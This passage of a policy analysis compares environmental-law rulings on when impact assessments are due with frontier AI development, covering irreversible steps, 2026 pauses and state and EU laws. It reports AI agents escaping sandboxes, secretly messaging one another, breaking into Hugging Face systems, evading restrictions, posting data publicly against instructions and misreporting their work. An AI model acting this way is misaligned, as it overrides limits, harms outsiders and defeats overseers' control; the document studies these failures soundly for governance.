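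The Supreme Court reversed Wright's decision in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Justice Powell, writing for seven justices, found proposals for single mines and for a national leasing programme but none for the region. Without a regional plan, he wrote, nobody could predict how much mining there would be, so an impact statement would have nothing definite to analyse. He also held that judges could not use the four questions to set an earlier date. Under the statute, the impact statement was due when the agency made its recommendation or report on a proposal, and the statute "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". If courts did the balancing, agencies would not know when their duty began, opponents would sue early, and officials would write statements for projects that never went ahead.

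Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, disagreed on this point. The government had said that a regional statement would take more than three years to write, and the law required the statement to be ready along with the proposal. An agency that might propose a plan within three years therefore had to begin writing at once. But under the majority's rule, no court could enforce that duty until the proposal appeared. By then the agency would have made up its mind, and a judge could only stop a finished plan and order a study that the agency would be tempted to use to justify the plan. The majority accepted that agencies must consider the environment while a proposal is taking shape, but left them to do so without court supervision.

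Powell's rule is easier to follow than Wright's, but it lets the agency influence its own deadline by choosing when to make a proposal. That matters more for research than for coal. A government can study a coalfield and still leave the coal in the ground, but paying to develop a reactor already makes the reactor more likely.

### What survives of the 1973 ruling

*Kleppe* did not overrule the breeder decision, and Powell cited it on another point. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) said it was "far from clear" that the justices would have rejected the four questions in the breeder case, because the Commission conceded that it had a programme. This is a reasonable reading of the facts, but Powell's objection to judges weighing factors was general and would be hard to limit to coal cases.

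Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court removed one of the decision's two statutory grounds when it held in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* that agencies need no impact statement for their budget requests. The other ground, that a technology programme can itself be a major federal action, remained.

Later challengers found it difficult to use. In 1985 a trial court considered a renovation that would let an Army laboratory in Utah test new toxins and biological agents. The court held that the Army did not yet have to study the effects of such tests because it had "contemplated" them but not "proposed" them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985). It found the Army's assessment of the renovation inadequate, however. The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987) held that the Agriculture Department needed no programme-level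 statement for its research on farm animals because a decision to concentrate on breeding larger and faster-growing animals was not a proposal, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Lyng*.

A federal technology programme can therefore still need its own impact statement, and Wright's account of how investment biases decisions is as persuasive as before. Courts can no longer use his four questions to require a statement before there is a proposal, but an agency or a legislature could still use them to decide when a statement is due.

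### The first release of engineered bacteria

Wright returned to new technology in the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Two University of California scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, wanted to protect potatoes, tomatoes and beans from frost, which certain bacteria trigger on plants. They planned to treat the crops with a genetically altered version of the bacteria that they hoped would not trigger frost. This would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment.

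The university took research money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so it needed NIH's approval. NIH had banned all such releases in 1976 but in 1978 gave its director the power to make exceptions. Its advisory committee first supported the experiment by 7 votes to 5, with two abstentions, and the director postponed a decision. After the scientists cut the sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour and the director approved the experiment.

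Wright found that NIH had hardly examined the main risk, that the bacteria might spread. The record contained one sentence on the subject, copied almost word for word from the scientists' application. It said that only a few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody had asked what those few might do, even though NIH had warned in its 1976 impact statement that a dangerous organism might multiply outdoors and that ending the experiments would not stop it. The court kept the experiment on hold until NIH had done a proper assessment.

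The appeals court was more lenient about the earlier stages. The trial judge thought that NIH should have written a full impact statement in 1978, when it changed its rules to allow exceptions. Wright disagreed because NIH could still refuse every experiment, so the rule change was not necessarily the "point of commitment", a phrase he took from the Palisades oil-lease case. He also lifted the trial judge's ban on approving other releases. NIH did not need a programme-level statement if it studied each experiment carefully, but it had to consider whether to write one because it was about to receive many applications.

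The two technology cases are reasonably consistent. The Atomic Energy Commission was working to bring a single technology to market, and its commitment grew with every budget. NIH also funded genetic research, but in *Heckler* its role was to decide whether to approve releases, and it could wait to assess them until someone proposed one.

MacKinnon agreed with the result but worried that a programme-level statement would invite delay in a young and promising field. He wrote that the altered bacteria closely resembled ones already living in nature, and that the challengers had said nothing while NIH was inviting comments. A trial court later allowed this kind of research, upholding a federal permit for testing genetically altered bacteria in March 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

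### What became of the breeder

The government published the programme-level statement in December 1975, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* (1982) supplemented it. By then the argument had moved to the demonstration plant the government planned to build on the Clinch River in Tennessee. In his *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, President Carter called the plant "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" and complained that the government still had to spend $15 million a month on it.

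In 1982 a court halted work on the Clinch River breeder reactor because of a flawed impact statement, but an appeals judge overruled the order, and bulldozers began clearing the site on 22 September, as *Perils of Clinch River* reported. Lack of money stopped the project. Its estimated cost had risen from $400 million into the billions, and on 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against a plan to fund construction, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, by the League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group. The Comptroller General's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1983) confirmed that Congress's refusal to pay allowed the Energy Department to end the project. Concerns that plutonium would spread and that breeders would not be economic for decades did more to end the programme than concerns about safety.

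This history counts against part of Wright's opinion. He assumed that commercial breeders would arrive and that only the timing was uncertain, relying on an agency forecast that utilities would build 49 in the 1980s and 453 in the 1990s. The forecast was badly wrong. The investment also did not compel anyone to use the technology, although Wright's claim was about technologies that had reached commercial feasibility, which the breeder never did. The investment did keep a doubtful project going for a decade after the ruling. There is little sign that the impact statement decided the outcome, since Congress also had the cost estimates.

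### The four questions and a frontier AI model

A privately funded training run that needs no federal approval falls outside NEPA. Federal research funding can bring a non-federal developer under it, as in *Heckler*, where the university had accepted NIH's approval as a condition of its funding. Private companies without such funding could submit their experiments to NIH voluntarily, and the trial judge declined to block NIH's approval of those. No court has applied Wright's questions to an AI developer, so this section answers them by analogy, for a company that already sells one frontier model and is planning the training programme for the next.

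**Feasibility.** The company has a better record than the Atomic Energy Commission had. It has already built and sold a similar product, and it expects the next one in months, not decades. The breeder reactor is a reason to distrust developers' forecasts, but the risk of assessing a model that never appears is fairly small. Whether the model will have a particular dangerous ability is a separate question that belongs under information and severity.

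**Information.** This is the weakest part of the case for an early assessment. The Commission could multiply the waste from one plant by the number of plants. An AI developer has tests of its earlier models and results from smaller training runs, but the new model may have an ability that none of them predicted. Wright's comparison with the cost-benefit analysis still partly applies. If the developer tells investors how much better the model will be at writing software, it can also estimate how much better the model will be at breaking into computer systems, because the skills overlap. It may have much less evidence about whether the model will deceive its testers. An honest assessment before training would have to list such questions as open, and the developer would have to return to them once there is a model to test.

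Buying chips closes off few options by itself, since the company can use them to train a different model or rent them out. The pressure to proceed comes later and resembles the pressure Wright described. A company that has spent heavily on a finished model can recover the money only by using the model or selling access to it, so a bad test result at that stage comes when withholding the model is most expensive. Money and staff devoted to one approach are also unavailable for others, including approaches that might be safer.

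**Severity.** Wright asked how bad the effects would be if the technology succeeded. If a model helped a novice make a biological weapon, the effects would be very bad, even if such an outcome is unlikely. In a report quoted in *Heckler*, a House subcommittee used the phrase "low probability, high consequence risk" for engineered organisms, and it fits this case too. The Commission agreed that the breeder would produce a great deal of waste, whereas people who build AI models disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

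On balance, the questions support an assessment before the main training run, with large gaps that the company fills in as it learns more. Under *Kleppe*, there would also have to be a proposal. A plan with a budget, an amount of training compute and a start date would probably qualify, but a general ambition to build more capable models would not, just as the Agriculture Department's interest in larger animals did not. Marshall's objection also applies, because an assessment that takes three months and must be ready when the company approves the run has to be started three months earlier. Wright's suggested yearly check would be too infrequent for a company that trains several models a year.

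## Which steps in building a frontier AI model are hard to undo?

In the environmental cases, judges looked for the step after which an agency could no longer refuse a project. AI development has few steps as clear as signing a lease, because a developer can stop or delete its own model at almost any time. But the developer may be unable to undo what happened while the model existed.

A developer cannot undo harm already done. If a model under test breaks into another company's computers, switching it off prevents more damage but does not repair what it has done. Nobody can recall copies that have spread outside the company, such as weights that outsiders have downloaded or private data that an AI agent (a model working through a task with software tools) has posted online. A developer may also have spent or promised so much that it probably won't stop, even though it still could.

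This classification is an analogy with environmental law, not an existing legal test for AI. *Metcalf* and *Save Tara* were mostly about the momentum that early commitments give a project. The oil-lease cases relied on the government keeping the power to veto drilling, which is enough when nothing happens on the land between the lease and the drilling plan. An AI model can cause harm before release, while its developer can still refuse to release it.

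### Compute contracts and pretraining

The first large commitment is to chips, buildings and electricity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its policy newsletter that it had joined a data centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio. It expected the project to support 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. It also promised a $40 million community fund and up to $84 million in credits for Ohio students to use Codex, its coding product.

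The company could use the capacity for a different model or rent it out, so this spending rules out few alternatives by the standard of *WildWest Institute v. Bull*. But promises of jobs and funds to a county resemble the public assurances in *Save Tara*. These promises make it harder to stop building large models altogether, and a safety assessment of any one model would not address that.

Pretraining uses computing time that the developer cannot get back. The developer can pause it, save the current weights (a checkpoint) and continue later, so an interruption mostly causes delay. The risk to outsiders is fairly low at this stage because the model normally has no tools to act with.

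However, a thief could now copy the weights. Even the developer may not know where all its own copies are. After the Hugging Face incident, described below, OpenAI shut down the models involved and locked away their weights. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, but the company then found another checkpoint on its own systems, little used but not hidden, and shut it down on 29 July.

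Developers also build new models from existing ones, so a fault found late may affect several of them. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running both the research model at the centre of the incident and models derived from it.

### Reinforcement learning with tools

Once a model is being trained with tools and some network access, a mistake in confining it can affect other people before the developer considers the model finished.

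OpenAI's report traces the July incident back to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent received a task that required internet access, which it was not supposed to have. It tried to get access anyway and failed. Other agents, which were supposed to work separately, began leaving messages for one another. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity.

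Training can also make such behaviour persist. In July, after OpenAI had removed the agents' first means of exchanging messages, agents running the research model found another. OpenAI notes that this model had trained while the first means was available. It is plausible, though not proven, that the model learned the habit in training. If so, repairing the computer system would not have been enough. OpenAI would have had to train the habit out of the model or return to an earlier checkpoint and lose the later training.

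A second case followed on 20 September, when an agent training on a search task reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

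OpenAI's safety case for this work, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected this but did not stop it. An agency that keeps a veto under *Peterson* can use it by sending a letter, whereas a developer's power to stop a training run depends on equipment that may fail.

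### Testing and the Hugging Face incident

The most serious known harm of 2026 occurred during a safety test. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release.

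OpenAI missed several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Investigators linked the alert to one of the tests, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

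Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. In an independent investigation with the AI safety group Redwood Research, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

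Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI found that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and put some private data in public datasets. A company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild its machines, but it may be unable to recall copies of its private code and data.

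OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of similar incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia or leaked private images from ChatGPT users (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during tests after the company accidentally connected them to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

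A law that required an assessment only before release would not have covered the research model. Requiring more capability evaluations would not have been enough either, because the evaluation was the dangerous activity. *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* involved a similar difficulty, since the field trial of the altered bacteria was also their first release. NIH could examine the plan for the trial beforehand, and a developer can do the same for a test, but the developer has to decide how strong the confinement must be before the test has shown what the model can do.

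### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is easier to reverse, at least while it is small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group of staff used under monitoring. During that use, the model repeatedly worked around restrictions that earlier models would have accepted, which the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

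OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI knew of no serious evasion of the safeguards.

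This is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model from its own staff and fix it at a bearable cost. It also shows why an assessment cannot be complete before this step, since the tests did not reveal the failures before people used the model for real work.

The same model provided a small example of a copy that nobody could take back. In an internal test, it found a better method for a public contest in training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told the model to post the result only on the company's internal messaging system, but the model also posted it on the contest's public page. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but some contestants had already read it. Six record-setting entries later cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The method was harmless, but withdrawing the post would have been just as ineffective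 if it had contained instructions for attacking a hospital's computers.

Wider internal use would be harder to reverse. Once most of a company's programmers rely on a model, withdrawing it slows their work, including work on the next model. The code it wrote also stays in the company's systems after the model is withdrawn, and someone may need to check that code.

### Partner access

During outside testing, few customers depend on the model, and the developer can cut off a tester's account. But it can't take back what the tester has already learned from the model. If the tester receives the weights instead of an account, the developer has to trust the tester to delete them.

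Giving a partner access to a model also splits responsibility for confining it between two organisations. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol during outside cybersecurity tests. The model had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how it could and could not use it. The Institute identified this as a possible contributing cause.

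### Release as a service and publication of weights

A developer that offers a model as a service keeps the weights, so it can add restrictions, limit some abilities to approved users or withdraw the model entirely. OpenAI used some of these options when it released a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for release but planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first.

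Withdrawing a model from service does not undo what users have already done with it. A user who has used it to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw, and a user who has used it to steal a file still has the file. Withdrawal also becomes more expensive as customers build products on the model, because the developer loses their payments and the customers have to replace the model in products that people already use.

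Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. It can delete the download page, but it cannot delete other people's copies, monitor their use or make their owners install a correction. Of all the steps, this one is most like the leases on the 28,000 acres in *Peterson*, except that the government could still impose conditions on the oil companies, while a developer has no practical way to enforce conditions on anonymous users who download a model.

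The three kinds of irreversibility grow at different rates. Spending builds up from the beginning. Serious harm to outsiders becomes possible once the model can use tools, well before release. Copies of the weights are a risk from pretraining onwards, but they cannot be recalled once the developer publishes them or someone steals them.

| Step | What the developer commits | What it can reverse, and at what cost | What it may be unable to undo |
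|---|---|---|---|
| Compute contracts | Money, sites and promises to local communities | It can use the capacity for other models or rent it out, perhaps at a loss | Momentum towards building more large models |
| Pretraining | Computing time and staff | It can pause and resume, or delete the model and lose the investment | Theft of the weights |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | More computing time, and exposure of any system the model can reach | It can stop the run or return to a checkpoint, losing later training | Harm to outsiders during training |
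| Testing | Exposure to a model that may have fewer safeguards than usual | It can stop the test quickly if monitoring and shutdown work, at the cost of delay | Harm to outsiders, and private data already copied |
| Internal deployment | Staff time and growing reliance on the model | It can suspend access cheaply while few people use it | Information the model has already sent out |
| Partner access | Some control over how others use the model | It can close accounts at little cost | What partners learned, or weights they kept |
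| Release as a service | Customer relationships and expected income | It can restrict or withdraw the model, at a cost that rises with use | Harm already done with the model |
| Publication of weights | All control over copies | It can stop distributing the model itself | Every copy that others hold |

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI interrupted its work at several of these steps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Kahn reports that the pause began in late July. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and early evidence that Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks. On 7 August, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

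The August pause was "narrower than the word implies", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It estimated that the added monitoring would need roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Experts who spoke to *Fortune* estimated that the computing used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding the value of the lost training time.

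The September pause was broader. After the 20 September breach, OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that training resumed in offline environments that its strongest models had tried to break out of.

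During that pause OpenAI also gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had launched earlier in September. The new model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, and it was days or weeks from its public debut when the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She also said it was worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

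### Did the money already spent decide the outcome?

OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than what it was selling, but refused to release it because of a bad test result. This is a clear counterexample to any strong version of Judge Wright's claim, in the breeder reactor case, that heavy spending on a technology compels its use.

But the refusal probably cost OpenAI little money by the standards of the industry. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. Customers therefore had a recent alternative, and OpenAI expected its future models to be even more capable. If GPT-6.1 shared most of its training with GPT-6, as the version number suggests, most of the money had already produced something the company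 could sell. Similarly, in *WildWest*, the Forest Service left out some of the trees it had paid to mark but went ahead with the rest of its project.

Wright's argument depends on how long the developer must wait for an alternative. In nuclear power the wait was many years, so giving up the breeder meant giving up a large part of the country's energy plan. A frontier AI company may have another model within months, so it can give up a single version more easily than Wright's argument implies. We can infer little from this about whether it would give up a whole generation of models or stop building larger ones.

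The original Astra was a harder test, and its result is ambiguous. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had confirmed that level and cleared the model for release with extra safeguards. In *Peterson*'s terms, OpenAI imposed conditions on the release instead of refusing it.

The company had some evidence to support release. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the company was testing its own product, and its investment also favoured release, so we can't tell from these tests whether the evidence or the investment decided the matter.

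Meanwhile, the largest commitments continued. OpenAI announced the Ohio data centre in the same newsletter issue as the August pause. It delayed some runs and dropped one version, but there is no sign that it reduced its long-term plans.

### Would a developer under greater pressure also stop?

OpenAI had unusual reasons to pause. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company had just caused a widely reported cyberattack, and lawmakers and experts were demanding that AI companies slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A developer whose failures had remained private would face much less of this pressure.

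Competition makes it harder for a developer to pause. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. That argument may be correct, but any company that found a pause too expensive could also make it, so a voluntary promise to stop is least reliable when rivals are close behind.

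OpenAI said its own pause hurt its competitive position and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The claim could be true even though a company that has paused would want its rivals to face the same limits. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by developers and government measures to change their incentives. President Trump has shown little interest in such measures, telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

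Outsiders also see a biased sample of cases. OpenAI announced its pauses, but a company that saw equally bad results and carried on would have no reason to say so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the known cases how often developers stop when they should, and they can tell even less about a company with a single product, heavy debts and a rival about to launch.

A developer that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume, and OpenAI twice resumed too early. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents escaped again the next day. It resumed most of its paused training in August with stronger controls, and another agent escaped on 20 September. Nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused either restart, and OpenAI may have misjudged its repairs. But OpenAI was judging whether those repairs were good enough while also bearing the cost of each extra day of delay.

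The 2026 pauses are better evidence of what is technically possible than of what developers will choose to do. OpenAI stopped large training runs and later resumed them, locked away weights, withdrew a model from its own staff and cancelled a launch shortly before the planned date. If a regulator ordered another developer to take these steps, complying would be expensive but feasible, provided the order came before the weights were public.

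## When do current AI laws and company rules require an assessment?

Most binding deadlines in AI law fall on the day a developer releases a model. During training and testing before release, developers mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. The main laws are those of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Congress has several proposals but has passed none.

### California's SB 53

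California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers a company once it begins training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

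A large developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

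The report may appear at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no time to read it and object before the release. This matters most when the developer publishes the weights.

Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. So a testing company can receive the model, and the developer's own staff can use it for months, before any report exists. For internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This clause sets the date for reporting an assessment but not for carrying one out, so a summary could arrive after staff had used the model for eleven weeks.

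In California, the duty to assess comes from the developer's own safety framework. Every large developer must publish one that describes how it reviews its assessments when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". If a developer doesn't comply with its framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The law in effect makes companies' promises binding but lets them decide what to promise. A developer would have to conduct a review before every reinforcement learning run if it had promised to, but no earlier review would be required of a developer that had promised reviews only before release and before extensive internal use.

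Under SB 53, the developer can also change the promise it made in its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, so a weaker rule could take effect before anyone outside knew about it. Under *Kleppe*, a federal agency can influence its deadline by choosing when to make a proposal. A developer under SB 53 has more freedom because it writes the rule that sets the deadline.

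The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell, before it starts training, that the law will cover it. The definition of "deploy" is not among those it must review, so this procedure is unlikely to move the main deadline to an earlier stage.

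### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment, New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repealed that version and replaced it with a text close to California's, without the ban.

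Dropping the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models matters more than any of the changes to dates, because the ban would have given the assessment legal consequences. Under the new text, a developer that honestly reports a serious risk may still release the model, unless its own framework forbids that. NEPA similarly does not stop an agency from approving a project after reporting that it would cause serious environmental harm.

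New York's main deadline is the same as California's. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a copy of the code as it stood in October 2026, requires the report before or at the same time as deployment. Every three months, a developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use. To use a different schedule, it needs the agreement of the state office in charge, whereas in California it only has to inform the state in writing.

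From January, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the only one of the state's duties that a developer must meet before it can lawfully start developing a model there. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the developer must renew it every two years or when those details change. It does not have to include information about risk, although the office can ask for more. If the office asked about planned training runs, the statement could serve as an early warning, but the developer would still not have to assess anything.

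EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration was open and that the Attorney General had set up a team to enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency and report critical safety incidents, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

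McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, says the state's requirements for model reports and audits both start on 1 January 2028. Developers must report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers must provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can more easily check their claims.

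Under the new audit requirement, a large developer must hire an independent third party once a year to check whether it has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer that first becomes large after the start date gets 90 days before the duty applies.

This kind of audit happens on a fixed schedule, regardless of when a model is developed or released. A developer that trains several models a year could train, release and replace a model between two audits. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed its rules, which does not show whether a particular model is safe. Even so, the audit may affect what happens before release. A developer that has promised a review before staff use a model will find it harder to skip that review if an outsider will later ask for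 the records.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU has the earliest notice requirement. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or after the company learns that it will. Developers budget their computing in advance, so the second deadline can fall before training has finished or even begun. The notification does not include a full assessment of the model's risks.

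The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from its development. The Act does not specify when to do this, but the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that does not sign must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

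A developer that follows the Code sets trigger points for lighter evaluations during the model's life. It can define them by training compute, elapsed time, stage of development or the number of people with access. It must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the EU market. It also gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by then, or shortly afterwards if it files an interim version.

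Of the laws considered here, this is the only one that provides for checks on the model during training, but the developer chooses the trigger points and the thorough assessment comes at the end. *Wells* put most of the assessment at the principal decision. If the decision to begin a large training run is the principal one, an AI developer following the Code does most of its assessment too late.

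Research models are a larger gap. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Its explanatory recitals also exclude models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company can therefore argue that the Act never applies to a model it plans to keep for its own researchers, but if it plans to sell the model, it has good reason to assess it during training because the assessment will be due anyway.

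Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. None of the three American state laws grants an equivalent power over models. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so it can use these powers only after a model is released. The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with other parts of the law, especially the rules for high-risk systems, and did not change the deadlines for general-purpose models.

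### Federal proposals

The federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a Senate draft that became public in September 2026, a draft bill from Anthropic, and an outline by Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer. None is law yet, so none requires a developer to assess a model by any date.

In October 2026 OpenAI again called for stronger public institutions "to conduct pre-deployment evaluations" of frontier models. Under its plan, the government would evaluate a model before release, but the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline.

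Such a rule protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency, which could otherwise block a model for months without having to justify a refusal. But it also means the government can lose its chance to object by doing nothing. In the terms of the oil-lease cases, the right to refuse would expire on a fixed date, even if the study was unfinished. The most capable and unusual models most need evaluation, but they would probably also take the longest to evaluate, so the deadline would be most likely to pass before their evaluations were finished.

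Under European environmental law, an authority's silence cannot count as approval. In *Commission v Belgium* (C-230/00, 2001), the European Court of Justice held that tacit permits were incompatible with several environmental directives, including the one on impact assessment, because the authorities had to examine each application individually. In its 2023 amendments to NEPA, Congress instead let a company whose review was late ask a court to set a new deadline, which put pressure on the agency without treating an unfinished study as finished. A court order would be slow for AI development, but a short extension that the evaluators had to justify in writing would work in much the same way.

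### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU Code. At least California can therefore enforce any promises OpenAI makes there about timing.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development and after deployment. The word "may" leaves OpenAI free not to assess a model during training. Before deployment, however, covered models go through evaluations that estimate whether they have reached a new tier of risk, such as being able to carry out cyberattacks on well-defended targets without human help. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced that risk.

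OpenAI's framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally, but to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model will get around oversight. That wording would not obviously cover an internal model that helped staff with dangerous biological work. The framework does let OpenAI approve a model for continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable, which suggests some review of those steps, but it doesn't specify when that review would happen.

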